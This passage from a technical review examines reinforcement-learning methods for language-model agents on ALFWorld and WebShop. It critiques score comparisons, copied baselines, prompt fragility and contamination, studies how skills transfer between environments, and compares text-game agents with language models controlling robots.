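Even these estimates are probably too optimistic, because the three results often come from a single trained model. Du and colleagues report that they trained one model, kept it fixed, and tested it with three random seeds. The HGPO and ProGPO papers and Huo and colleagues also describe their seeds as part of testing. The spread of such results measures how much the agent's play varies between tests, but not how much better or worse an agent from a second training run might be.

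Luck can also raise a score when researchers try several settings and report the best result. Huo and colleagues' method, EFCA, adjusts the reward for each step according to the environment's reply, so that "Nothing happens" counts against an action. They tried four strengths for this adjustment and got ALFWorld scores of 94.9%, 93.0%, 95.3% and 94.3%. The scores go down, up and down again as the strength increases, which looks more like noise than a real optimum. Their main result is the highest of the four. If they used the same test games to choose the setting and to report the result, that figure is somewhat too high.

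### What happens when someone reruns the old method

The HGPO paper includes an unplanned test of how software affects scores. The researchers reran GiGPO and HGPO after an update to verl-agent, which they say left the algorithms unchanged. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld's seen tasks, where the step limit also stayed the same.

| Model and past steps | GiGPO, old code | GiGPO, new code | HGPO's lead, old code | HGPO's lead, new code |
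|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, two steps | 85.4 | 90.2 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 1.5B, four steps | 85.2 | 93.3 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| 7B, two steps | 89.8 | 93.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 7B, four steps | 90.9 | 95.6 | 3.9 | 0.3 |

The update raised GiGPO's score by 3 to 8 points. In all four settings, this gain was larger than HGPO's lead over GiGPO with the old code. For the 7-billion-parameter model with four past steps, HGPO led by 5.5 points on unseen tasks before the update and trailed by 0.3 after it.

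For the WebShop runs, the researchers also doubled the step limit from 15 to 30, so two things changed at once. The scores rose or fell by no more than about 3 points, which suggests that trained agents rarely need the extra steps. Still, the paper's main WebShop comparison compares these 30-step results with PPO and GRPO scores that match the 15-step scores from 2025.

Other papers' results for GRPO and GiGPO also vary. The next table lists success rates from separate sets of runs. The rows for GraphGPO, another method from 2026, come from Huo and colleagues, who copied them from the GraphGPO paper.

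| Source of the runs | Model | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, GiGPO | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO paper | 1.5B | 72.8 | 86.7 | 56.8 | 65.0 |
| ProGPO paper | 1.5B | 75.8 | 85.5 | 56.8 | 67.6 |
| GraphGPO paper | 1.5B | 77.9 | 90.9 | 71.4 | 73.8 |
| GiGPO paper | 7B | 77.6 | 90.8 | 66.1 | 72.8 |
| HGPO paper, new code | 7B | 78.6 | 93.3 | – | – |
| GraphGPO paper | 7B | 83.3 | 94.3 | 75.0 | 78.4 |

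A new method's apparent gain therefore depends on which of these rows its authors copy. Du and colleagues took their GiGPO scores from the 2025 paper. With the smaller model, their method scores 3.4 points higher than GiGPO in ALFWorld and 15.2 points higher in WebShop. Compared with the GraphGPO paper's runs of GiGPO, it would score 0.8 points lower in ALFWorld and 6.4 points higher in WebShop. Neither comparison is a fair test, because nobody ran the two methods side by side.

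The G2PO paper has a similar weakness. Its scores and spreads for PPO, GRPO and GiGPO match the 2025 ones to the decimal. It uses whichever version of GiGPO did better in each environment, which favors GiGPO. But if G2PO ran on newer software, part of its 8.3-point lead over GiGPO in ALFWorld may come from the software.

Copying scores from earlier papers also introduces mistakes. The ProGPO paper's table lists ALFWorld's task types in a different order from the 2025 paper but keeps the copied numbers in the old order. Gemini-2.5-Pro's 26.6% on Cool & Place therefore appears under Heat & Place.

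Huo and colleagues overstate EFCA's lead over HGPO with the 7-billion-parameter model because their table mistakenly repeats HGPO's scores for the smaller model, 92.0% in ALFWorld and 71.5% in WebShop. They report a lead of 4.0 points in ALFWorld. The scores in the HGPO paper for the larger model are 95.4% and 78.5%, which would reduce EFCA's lead to 0.6 points in ALFWorld and 0.4 in WebShop.

### Why large general models score below small trained ones

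Several papers also test large general-purpose models without training them on the tasks. Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro in 2025. In June 2026, the G2PO paper added two large open models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B. The last column shows the average reward in failed WebShop episodes, calculated from the task score and success rate.

| Model | ALFWorld success | WebShop success | WebShop task score | Average reward when failing |
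|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.0% | 23.7% | 31.8 | 0.11 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 60.3% | 35.9% | 42.5 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.1% | 18.0% | 31.6 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.9% | 17.2% | 27.6 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% | 83.1 | 0.52 |

Qwen3.5-397B has more than 250 times as many parameters as the small model that scores higher. If the scores in the table were directly comparable, a large model from 2026 would be worse at shopping than the imitation-trained agent of 2022, which succeeded 29% of the time.

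One explanation is that the small model practiced for 19,200 episodes in each environment before its test, while the large models had no practice. The prompt does little to make up for this, since it contains no worked example and omits WebShop's 15-step limit. A trained agent learns to buy in time because it gets no reward if it runs out of steps, but an untrained one may keep comparing products, as the human experts did.

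The rewards in failed episodes fit this explanation. A rule that buys the first search result averages about 0.40 when it fails, because even a product chosen this way usually meets some of the customer's conditions. Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged only 0.10 in its failed episodes. If its wrong purchases also averaged 0.40, only about 16% of all its episodes ended in a wrong purchase and nearly half ended with no purchase. By the same calculation, Qwen3.5-397B made no purchase in 57% of its episodes.

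This is an inference, not something the papers report. The rule ran in a different set-up, and an agent can also earn nothing by buying the wrong kind of product. But if the estimate is roughly right, Gemini-2.5-Pro bought the right product in about two-thirds of the episodes in which it bought anything, close to the trained model's 65%. Its low score would then be due more to failing to finish in time than to misjudging products. However, the episodes it finished may have been the easier ones.

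On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-397B solved 96.6% of Pick & Place tasks and 70.4% of Cool & Place tasks, but none of the Heat & Place tasks. Heating and cooling take the same number of steps, so a lack of planning ability cannot explain the difference. The model may have tried to put the food in the microwave, a mistake that the *StateFlow* prompt warns against. Adding a one-sentence warning to the model's prompt might raise its score considerably.

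The sample is also small. The percentages for the two open models match whole numbers of successes in 128 episodes, including 13 Heat & Place and 27 Cool & Place episodes. Neither test set contains that many Cool & Place games, so the test probably repeated some games.

Earlier results confirm how much the prompt matters. With worked examples in their prompts, PaLM solved 71% of ALFWorld's unseen tasks and Rozanov and Rei's GPT-3.5 agent solved 77%. Both scored higher than the newer and generally stronger GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro in the table.

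The scores also go out of date quickly. In November 2026, Du and colleagues still used 2025 scores for GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro to represent closed models. Beating those scores doesn't show how a small trained model compares with the leading models of late 2026.

### How fragile the prompts are

Good prompting scores also have a weakness. In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (2025), Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati changed one part of the ReAct prompt at a time and tested seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in ALFWorld and WebShop.

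The original ReAct prompt for ALFWorld contains two solved games with thoughts written between the actions, such as "Now I find a spraybottle (2). Next, I need to take it." ReAct's makers had credited its success to these thoughts. Bhambri and colleagues moved all the thoughts to the start of each example, and the models did better. When they then replaced the useful thoughts with an empty phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step, the models did about as well as before.

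Success fell far more sharply when Bhambri and colleagues changed the examples. ReAct always shows the model two solved games of the same type as the one it has to play. The researchers instead used examples from a closely related type. A model that had seen how to put one object somewhere, for instance, often failed to put two objects there. They conclude that the models were mostly adapting the nearest example rather than reasoning about the task.

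The evidence is strong for the models tested, but these all date from 2024 or earlier, and later models may depend less on close examples. The evidence also means that PaLM's 71% measures the model with help from a person, who knew the type of each task and supplied two example solutions for that type.

The trained agents have a similar advantage. They practise on thousands of games of the same six types used in the test, so their high scores don't show that they could handle a new type.

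### Could models have seen the answers?

ALFWorld has been public since 2020 and WebShop since 2022, and many papers print complete solutions to their tasks. A recent language model's general training data may include some of these solutions, a problem researchers call data contamination. Contamination would raise the model's scores without improving its skill.

The scores give little sign of contamination. Without training on the tasks, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solves 14.8% of ALFWorld games, and Qwen3.5-397B failed every Heat & Place game, although published solutions show the exact command for heating. Remembering older solutions could even lower a model's score, since releases from December 2024 on no longer accept the original "put" command. These results don't rule contamination out. A direct test would compare a model's success on the published games with its success on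 new ones of equal difficulty, which ALFWorld's generator could supply.

Contamination matters less for comparisons between training methods. If every method starts from the same Qwen2.5 model, each starts with whatever that model remembers.

### What a fixed protocol can establish

The best defence of these benchmarks is that researchers can hold everything constant except the training method. The ProGPO paper comes close to this by running GRPO, GiGPO, HGPO and its own method with the same model, batch size and step limits. It also lists copied scores for other methods, but bases its conclusions only on its own runs.

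Several such comparisons can be combined even when their absolute scores disagree. In all six sets of runs in the table above, GiGPO scores higher than GRPO in ALFWorld, by 9.7 to 14.7 points. Because this holds across different software, model sizes and research teams, it is good evidence that judging single steps helps in this environment. GiGPO also scores higher every time in WebShop, but its lead ranges from 2.5 to 10.8 points, so the size of the benefit there is uncertain.

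The ranking of GiGPO and HGPO is less settled. The HGPO paper reports WebShop success rates of 66.5% for GiGPO and 71.5% for HGPO, using the smaller model, a two-step history and a 30-step limit. The ProGPO paper, with the same model, history and limit, reports 67.6% for GiGPO and 65.6% for HGPO. Either result could be due to chance, or one team may have tuned a method better than the other.

Tuning can bias a comparison even under a fixed protocol. Researchers usually know their own method best and have the most reason to find settings that suit it, so using the same settings for every method may still favour the new one. A comparison by a team that isn't testing its own method would be more convincing.

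ALFWorld is also becoming less able to distinguish between good methods. An agent that succeeds on 96% of the unseen tasks fails only about five of them, so a better method can improve on it only in those five.

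## Whether skill learned in one environment carries over to another

An agent that solves nearly every ALFWorld task may have learned how to search and plan, or only how to play ALFWorld. Testing it in a different simulator is one way to find out. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of this kind in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They found very large gains in the environment used for training and small, uneven gains in others.

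### One training environment, five tests

Xi and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model in one of five environments and then tested it in all five. Besides ALFWorld and WebShop, they used SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts Minecraft items; and BabyAI, where it moves around a grid to reach or pick up coloured objects. They trained the models with *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a framework that connects many environments to the same RL methods. In the tests, each agent attempted every task eight times, with up to 20 steps per attempt.

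The table gives results for the larger model. The last two columns show the change from the untrained model, in points.

| Trained in | WebShop score | ALFWorld score | Gain in the training environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 28.6 | 26.6 | – | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 24.1 | 57.9 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 92.0 | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 16.8 | 14.9 | 5.9 |
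| TextCraft | 38.3 | 31.5 | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 28.1 | 21.8 | −3.2 |

Training in ALFWorld raised the model's ALFWorld score by 65 points and its WebShop score by less than six. Training in WebShop slightly lowered its ALFWorld score. Across all five training environments, the average gain was 41.5 points in the environment the model trained in and 3.4 points in the others.

Most of that 3.4-point gain comes from BabyAI, where the untrained model already scored 67 and training in any other environment helped. Without BabyAI as a test environment, the average gain in unseen environments is under two points. Training in other environments lowered the ALFWorld score by 1.4 points on average.

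The smaller model gained about as much on average, but in different environments. WebShop training raised its ALFWorld score from 13.2 to 23.1, whereas the larger model's score fell. The published table gives one score for each trained model and doesn't show how much scores vary between repeated training runs, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance.

Only an agent's improvement over the untrained model is evidence that skill transferred. In Xi and colleagues' test, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model already solved about a quarter of the ALFWorld tasks. *CAST* (2026), which trains agents on three games and then tests them in ALFWorld and WebShop, nevertheless treats any success there as carried over from the games.

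### What the WebShop scores measure

Xi and colleagues don't say whether their WebShop numbers are success rates or average rewards, but they must be average rewards, which include partial credit. The test has 200 shopping tasks with eight attempts each, or 1,600 episodes. The untrained model scores 28.59, which no whole number of successes can produce, since 457 successes would give 28.56% and 458 would give 28.63%. The ALFWorld numbers are success rates. For example, 26.56% is 425 successes out of 1,600.

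This makes the small gain from ALFWorld training harder to interpret. In Yao and colleagues' test, the rule that buys the first search result scored 45.6, well above the ALFWorld-trained agent's 34.3. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ, but the agent could have gained its six points by completing more purchases, without choosing products any better.

### Studies that found losses

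Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, ran a similar experiment at Meta and found that training in either ALFWorld or WebShop lowered performance in the other. They used Llama-3.1-8B, which could hardly complete a WebShop task, so they first gave it 20 updates of WebShop practice. They made a second starting model by adding imitation training, mostly on expert solutions from SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, with some recordings from ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained each model with GRPO for 150 updates in one environment and repeated every experiment with three seeds.

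*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer from ALFWorld to WebShop with a smaller model and found almost no change. The table compares the three studies.

| Study | Starting model | WebShop, before and after ALFWorld training | ALFWorld, before and after WebShop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 15.3 → 21.9 (reward) | 13.2 → 23.1 |
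| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 28.6 → 34.3 (reward) | 26.6 → 24.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, brief WebShop practice | 34.4 → 15.2 | 25.8 → 10.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | the same, plus imitation | 38.3 → 30.5 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.2 → 5.7 | – |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the starting models. Llama had just been trained on WebShop and could lose that skill, while the Qwen models had no WebShop training to lose. The measures also differ, and an agent's average reward can rise even as it makes fewer perfect purchases. Neither explanation covers the fall from 25.8% to 10.8% in ALFWorld, because that model had not been trained there. The model family or the details of training may matter.

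In all the studies, any benefit in other environments was small. The largest gain in the table is ten points, whereas agents in the first two studies gained about 24 to 79 points in the environment used for training.

Lu and colleagues got a somewhat better result by also training the model during RL to predict the environment's response to each action, using the responses recorded in its own attempts. After this training in ALFWorld, the model succeeded on 10.8% of WebShop tasks. This was twice the untrained model's rate, but far below the 68.6% that the same method achieved with training in WebShop itself.

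### From easy tasks to hard ones

Transfer within one environment is much stronger. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones by how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did on them. They trained models on only one kind and tested them on both. The table gives the larger model's scores on the hard tasks.

| Training | WebShop, hard tasks | ALFWorld, hard tasks |
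|---|---|---|
| none | 17.4 | 21.4 |
| easy tasks only | 77.5 | 89.7 |
| hard tasks only | 81.4 | 94.6 |

A model trained only on easy tasks did nearly as well on hard tasks as one trained on hard tasks, perhaps because much of the difficulty lies in learning the environment's commands and routines, which both kinds of task share. The order of training mattered less. Training on easy tasks and then hard ones often gave the best results, but in WebShop the larger model did better when the two were mixed, scoring 86.5 against 83.0.

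Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, studied transfer between ALFWorld's task types. Their agents had to write commands without a list of valid ones. An agent trained with PPO on Pick & Place alone improved from 47% to 59% across all types in unseen rooms. An agent trained on the same amount of data spread over four types reached 80%.

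The four-type agent also did better on Pick & Place, with 82% against the specialist's 63%. Most of the four types include a Pick & Place task with cleaning, heating or cooling added, though Wang and Ammanabrolu describe them as seemingly unrelated to Pick & Place and call the result surprising. On the 24 unseen Pick & Place games, the difference would be about five.

In TextWorld games, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with two rooms and three objects improved from 3% to 27% in games with eight rooms and twelve objects. A model trained with eight rooms but only three objects reached 51% in those larger games, the same as one trained on them directly. In these games, practice at navigating carried over almost completely to rooms with more objects.

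### Training in several environments

If skill in one environment doesn't carry over to another, a practical alternative is to train the agent in both. Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs, and it mostly kept what it had learned first. After training in WebShop and then ALFWorld, it scored 86.0 in WebShop, down from 86.5, and 90.7 in ALFWorld. In the opposite order, it scored 87.8 in ALFWorld, down from 92.0, and 83.0 in WebShop. The largest loss was about nine points, in TextCraft after later training in SearchQA.

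Xi and colleagues conclude that a model trained this way matches or exceeds one trained only in the second environment. But in 15 of the 20 pairs it scored lower in that environment, and the average difference was 2.3 points. Prior training in another environment always lowered the final score in WebShop. Earlier training therefore did little harm, but it rarely gave the model a lasting benefit.

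Training in two environments sometimes helped the model in a third. After training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA, it scored 53.0 in WebShop, higher than after either one alone. But after ALFWorld and then BabyAI, it scored only 25.7 in WebShop, lower than the untrained model. The order could also matter. The model scored 24.1 in ALFWorld after training in BabyAI and then SearchQA, but 14.1 when the order was reversed.

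Xi and colleagues also compared training a model in all five environments one after another with training it on a random mixture of all five. The final results were similar for the few orders they tried, although the model forgot more in ALFWorld and SearchQA than in the others during the long sequences. One model can evidently learn the skills for all five environments, but because it trained in each of them, the experiment can't show how it would do in a sixth.

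Even a small amount of mixed data may protect an older skill. In Liu and colleagues' imitation training, only one example in 23 came from WebShop. After later ALFWorld training, the imitation-trained model lost a fifth of its WebShop success, while the model without the imitation stage lost more than half. Skills left out of the imitation data became more fragile. WebShop training lowered the imitation-trained model's success rate in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other model stayed at about 12.5%.

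Imitation can also make later learning harder. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained models to imitate solutions from ALFWorld and then trained them with RL in TextWorld. They also tried it with the environments swapped. Performance quickly collapsed in both cases, even though the two environments share an engine. They suspect that habits copied from one environment's solutions conflicted with the other's rules. Xi and colleagues saw no such collapse when both stages used RL, which suggests that copying an expert's exact commands makes what a model learns more specific to one environment than trial and error does.

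### Do valid-action lists make agents dependent?

One proposed reason for poor transfer is that agents are given a list of valid actions. An agent that learns to choose from such a list may never learn what makes an action possible. If so, the common practice of including the list in ALFWorld prompts would raise scores but weaken the skills that carry over to other environments.

The agents that Shridhar and colleagues (2020) trained with lists of valid commands solved no tasks in the 3-D simulator, where such a list is hard to produce without handwritten rules. Because these agents lost the list when they moved from text to images, either change could have caused the failure. The paper reports this result in a single sentence without numbers, and the agents were small networks with far less information about kitchens than a language model has.

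In the worst case of transfer that Xi and colleagues report, training on BabyAI lowered the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI was their only environment that listed the valid actions at every step. They argue that the model came to rely on this list and could no longer find a valid action without it.

Their other results don't fit this explanation well. The same model improved slightly in ALFWorld and by nearly six points in TextCraft, though neither supplied a list at each step. After BabyAI training, the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. BabyAI also differs from WebShop in many ways besides the list, such as having short tasks and a target that is often in view.

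In a project at Stanford, students tested the explanation by changing only the list. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in BabyAI twice, once with the list at every step and once with a few fixed examples of the command format instead.

| Test | Untrained | Trained with the list | Trained without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, list shown | 27.3 | 32.1 | 32.3 |
| BabyAI, no list | 18.8 | 27.3 | 28.1 |
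| ALFWorld, no list at each step | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| ALFWorld, list added | – | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Taking the list away lowered both trained models' scores by four or five points, and lowered the untrained model's score by more. Adding a list in ALFWorld didn't help. The students concluded that the model had learned a narrow strategy in BabyAI of going to the nearest plausible object and acting on it. In one ALFWorld episode, the task was to heat an apple. The model opened the fridge, found no apple, picked up a potato and spent the rest of the episode trying to heat or cool it.

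This is the best design of the three, because only the list changes, but the results are weak. A score of 1.3% means one success in 80 games, so the ALFWorld test could hardly have detected any harm from the lists. The models also gained only five points in BabyAI, compared with 25 for Xi and colleagues' model of the same size, and they may not have practised enough to become dependent. Each result comes from one training run. The students also did not test the larger model's fall in WebShop, which is the result that needs explaining.

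Liu and colleagues' experiment provides indirect evidence. They gave their agents a list of valid actions in every environment, in both training and testing, yet WebShop success still fell sharply after ALFWorld training. Transfer can therefore fail even when agents have the list, and narrow training tasks are the more likely general cause. Lists may still add to the problem. To find out, someone would have to train a 7-billion-parameter model in BabyAI with and without the list, several times each, and test it in WebShop.

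### What carries over and what does not

Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, the clearest case of useful transfer between environments. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pastes the whole request into the search bar and picks an item from the wrong category. The SearchQA-trained model searches for the key details and finds the right product.

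Better queries are probably only part of the reason, since the choice of query made little difference to Yao and colleagues' oracle. The oracle checked all 50 results, which an agent with 20 steps can't do. A good query therefore helps the agent more, but the agent also has to pick out the relevant facts on a crowded page. SearchQA gives practice in both writing queries and finding relevant facts.

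Agents also learn to waste fewer steps. After training on BabyAI's easy tasks, the smaller model needed an average of 4.2 steps in that environment, down from 10.8. It is less clear whether an agent stays efficient in a new environment, since in another of Xi and colleagues' examples, the agent trained on ALFWorld kept sending nearly the same query to SearchQA and getting the same replies.

Writing out its reasoning seems to help an agent keep its more general abilities. When Liu and colleagues removed written reasoning from both training and testing, the two models trained in ALFWorld succeeded on about 1% of WebShop tasks, down from 15.2% and 30.5%. Yet one of these models did slightly better in ALFWorld without reasoning, 77% against 73%. An agent can apparently learn ALFWorld's routines without reasoning through them, and its ALFWorld score alone would not show this.

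Liu and colleagues also cluttered the training text, for example by adding irrelevant objects to ALFWorld rooms and advertisements to WebShop pages. With the first starting model, this raised WebShop success after ALFWorld training from 15.2% to 23.8%, still below the 34.4% measured before training. With the second, it made no difference to WebShop success after ALFWorld training, but it raised ALFWorld success after WebShop training from 17.0% to 25.8%, slightly above the level before training. They suggest that agents keep more general skill when they have to pick out what matters from long descriptions and plan many steps ahead. Because they compared only four environments, they call their evidence for this indicative rather than conclusive.

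Command formats and environment-specific rules carry over least. Knowing that "heat apple 1 with microwave 1" works with the microwave door shut is useless in WebShop, and practice clicking WebShop's buttons doesn't help an agent word an ALFWorld command. An agent new to ALFWorld also learns little from its failed commands, because they all return the same message, "Nothing happens".

Xi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to sort failed episodes into eight types of error. Losing track of what they had already done or seen accounted for 4.3% of WebShop failures among agents trained there and 21.9% among agents trained elsewhere. In every environment, more than a tenth of failures involved an agent that became sure of its answer too early and stopped checking. These percentages are shares of failures, not of all episodes, and they depend on GPT-5-mini's judgment. Still, they suggest that keeping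 track of past steps depends partly on familiarity with the pages an agent has to remember.

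## From text commands to physical household tasks

Shridhar and colleagues built ALFWorld's text game to train agents for a 3-D simulator, and in 2020 they tested whether that training helped. In unseen rooms, their agent, BUTLER, succeeded less than a third as often when it had to use a camera and move through the simulator as it did in the text game. Today's language models control robots far better than BUTLER did, but they are still worse at handling objects than at deciding what to do with them.

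### How BUTLER works in 3-D

BUTLER has three parts, and only the text policy practises in the text game.

1. A detector finds the objects in the camera image, and a template turns them into a sentence, such as "On table 1, you see a mug 1, a tomato 1".
2. The text policy reads this sentence and the goal and writes a command, such as "take tomato 1".
3. A controller turns the command into movements.

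Shridhar and colleagues trained the detector separately, on random images from ALFRED's training rooms. For "go to", the controller follows a route planned on its ready-made map without checking the camera on the way. For "take", it sends the detector's outline of the object to the simulator. The policy never receives the image, so it can't correct the detector's mistakes.

### Where the successes went

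The policy had no further training in 3-D. The table gives success rates in percent for the agent trained on all six task types.

| Test | Seen | Unseen | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| text game | 40 | 35 | – |
| 3-D, perfect perception and movement | 37 | 26 | physical limits |
| 3-D, real detector and navigator | 19 | 10 | errors in seeing and moving |
| the same, with goals worded by people | 8 | 3 | unfamiliar language |

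On the 134 unseen tasks, these rates amount to about 47, 35, 13 and 4 successes.

In the second row, the agent identifies every object correctly and teleports to each receptacle, so the loss should come from physical limits, such as a pot that is too large for the microwave. Shridhar and colleagues also attribute the loss to misdetections and collisions, but neither should affect this agent.

Using the real detector and navigator caused the largest drop, 16 points in unseen rooms. The test adds both at once, so it can't separate the effects of poor vision and poor movement. It also leaves out part of the difficulty, since the map gives the agent the location of every cabinet. The last drop comes from language, and a modern language model would probably avoid most of it because it can interpret words like "chill" and "rag".

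Shridhar and colleagues trained eight agents with different random seeds and kept the one that scored best in text on the test tasks themselves, choosing separately for seen and unseen rooms. This inflates the text scores more than the 3-D scores, so part of the first drop may come from the selection. (The 37% quoted earlier for unseen text tasks comes from a separate experiment in the same paper.)

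For agents trained on a single task type, the largest drop in success came at different stages for different tasks. On unseen Heat & Place tasks, success fell from 83% in text to 60% in 3-D with perfect perception and movement, and then to 16% with the real detector and navigator. Heating in 3-D takes several movements around a microwave door, and each one can fail. Pick & Place needs fewer movements, and its success fell from 50% to 31% and then to 24% across the same stages.

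### Practising in text or in 3-D

One alternative is to train the agent in 3-D from the start. Shridhar and colleagues compared three ways of training an agent for 50,000 episodes and tested each agent in 3-D with perfect perception and movement. The training hours are calculated from the speeds they report.

| Training | Seen | Unseen | Time for 50,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| text only | 27.1% | 34.3% | 2.3 hours |
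| 3-D only | 33.6% | 23.1% | 15.4 hours |
| 75% text, 25% 3-D | 21.4% | 23.1% | 19.8 hours |

Training in text was about seven times faster than training in 3-D and gave better results in unseen rooms, which is the best evidence for ALFWorld's design. The agent trained in 3-D did better in seen rooms, apparently because it had overfitted to them.

The gap on the unseen test set is 15 games out of 134, about the smallest gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance. The gap on the seen test set is nine games out of 140, which could easily be luck. Each score is an agent's peak on that test set, which is why the text-trained agent has 34.3% here and 26% in the earlier test.

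Shridhar and colleagues suggest that text lets an agent learn the task without dealing with physical failures, either its own or those of the scripted expert that corrects it. If so, the 3-D agent did worse partly because its expert sometimes failed, and a more reliable expert might have narrowed the gap.

Turning images into words also helped. Two versions of the policy that received numerical image features instead of sentences solved 6.0% and 4.5% of unseen tasks, compared with 10.1% for BUTLER. A version that received no observations solved none.

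### Agents that see images but still type commands

Later researchers replaced BUTLER's parts with newer models and also found a fault in the environment. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023), which tested language models on ALFWorld tasks with images in place of text, found that 64 of 187 seen tasks and 52 of 190 unseen ones were impossible because of errors in ALFWorld's code for turning commands into movements. BUTLER faced a slightly different set of tasks, but some of its failures in 3-D may also come from faulty software rather than the difficulty of the physical world.

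The text game also gives the agent more information than the visual version. It names and numbers each object and lists objects that the camera image doesn't show. *VIPER* (2025) attributes the lower scores of agents that work from images to this difference. *Embodied Multi-Modal Agent trained by an LLM from a Parallel TextWorld* (2023) likewise attributes the high scores of language-model agents in the text game to its precise descriptions. The paper's agent, EMMA, works from images but learned from a language model that played the matching text game. EMMA did about as well as language models that received perfect descriptions, and it coped better with errors in observations. This supports the original idea that an agent that works from images can learn from text.

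However, EMMA still uses ALFWorld's commands. So does the agent in *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which looks at an image and picks a text command from a list of valid ones. These tests require agents to interpret images, but the simulator still handles the movement.

### Language models in control of robots

By late 2026, general-purpose language models could control robots they had not been trained to operate. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave several models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model practised for five episodes and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting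 and layouts.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Results varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and most models played a given melody on a toy piano in most episodes. But in 90 attempts to move a dish from a table to a dishwasher rack, only five dishes ended up there, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

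In ALFWorld, the dishwasher task would take about four commands: go to the table, take the dish, go to the dishwasher and put the dish in. The agent wouldn't have to search, because the instructions give the dish's location. Models that can find a checkmate on a chessboard can surely work out these four steps, so nearly all the failures must come from problems with seeing, reaching and gripping.

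Tests on real robots show a similar divide. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the leading model, on eight robots, from single arms to a humanoid. The model received human-written instructions but no demonstrations, and usually had an hour per attempt. A person judged the result and held an emergency stop.

| Task on real robots | Successes |
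|---|---|
| picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| folding cloth with one arm | 2 of 4 |
| navigation and search with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

The samples are small, but the contrast between the first row and the last is too large to be chance. Inserting a plug takes almost no planning, and it is within reach of robots trained differently. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household-style challenges describes a robot from the company Physical Intelligence that inserted a key and spread peanut butter. A person steers such a robot through the task hundreds of times, and a model trained on the recordings then does it alone. GPT-6 Astra probably lacked this kind of practised movement when it tried to insert the plug.

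AI models are quickly getting better at controlling robots. Ember-0 tests them on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each task. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts in November 2026, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. Within three months, the share of tasks that the best system completed in at least four out of five attempts rose from 25% to 43%, though most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

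### How much of the work is planning

ALFWorld is based on the assumption that one program can decide what to do while another carries it out. An experiment in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tests this assumption on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The experiment pairs GPT-6 Astra with π0.5, a smaller model that the researchers had trained to move the robot's arms in these tasks.

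| Who does what | Success rate |
|---|---|
| the small model works alone | 6.9% |
| Astra sets subgoals and the small model carries them out | 5.8% |
| Astra directs each movement itself | 15.6% |
| the small model proposes movements and Astra corrects them, four at a time | 25.8% |
| a similar arrangement, after Astra has studied demonstrations | 54.2% |

The second row is the closest to ALFWorld, and there Astra's subgoals brought no improvement. Its advice helped only when it could inspect and change the movements, so a model trained to give good high-level commands would have added little here.

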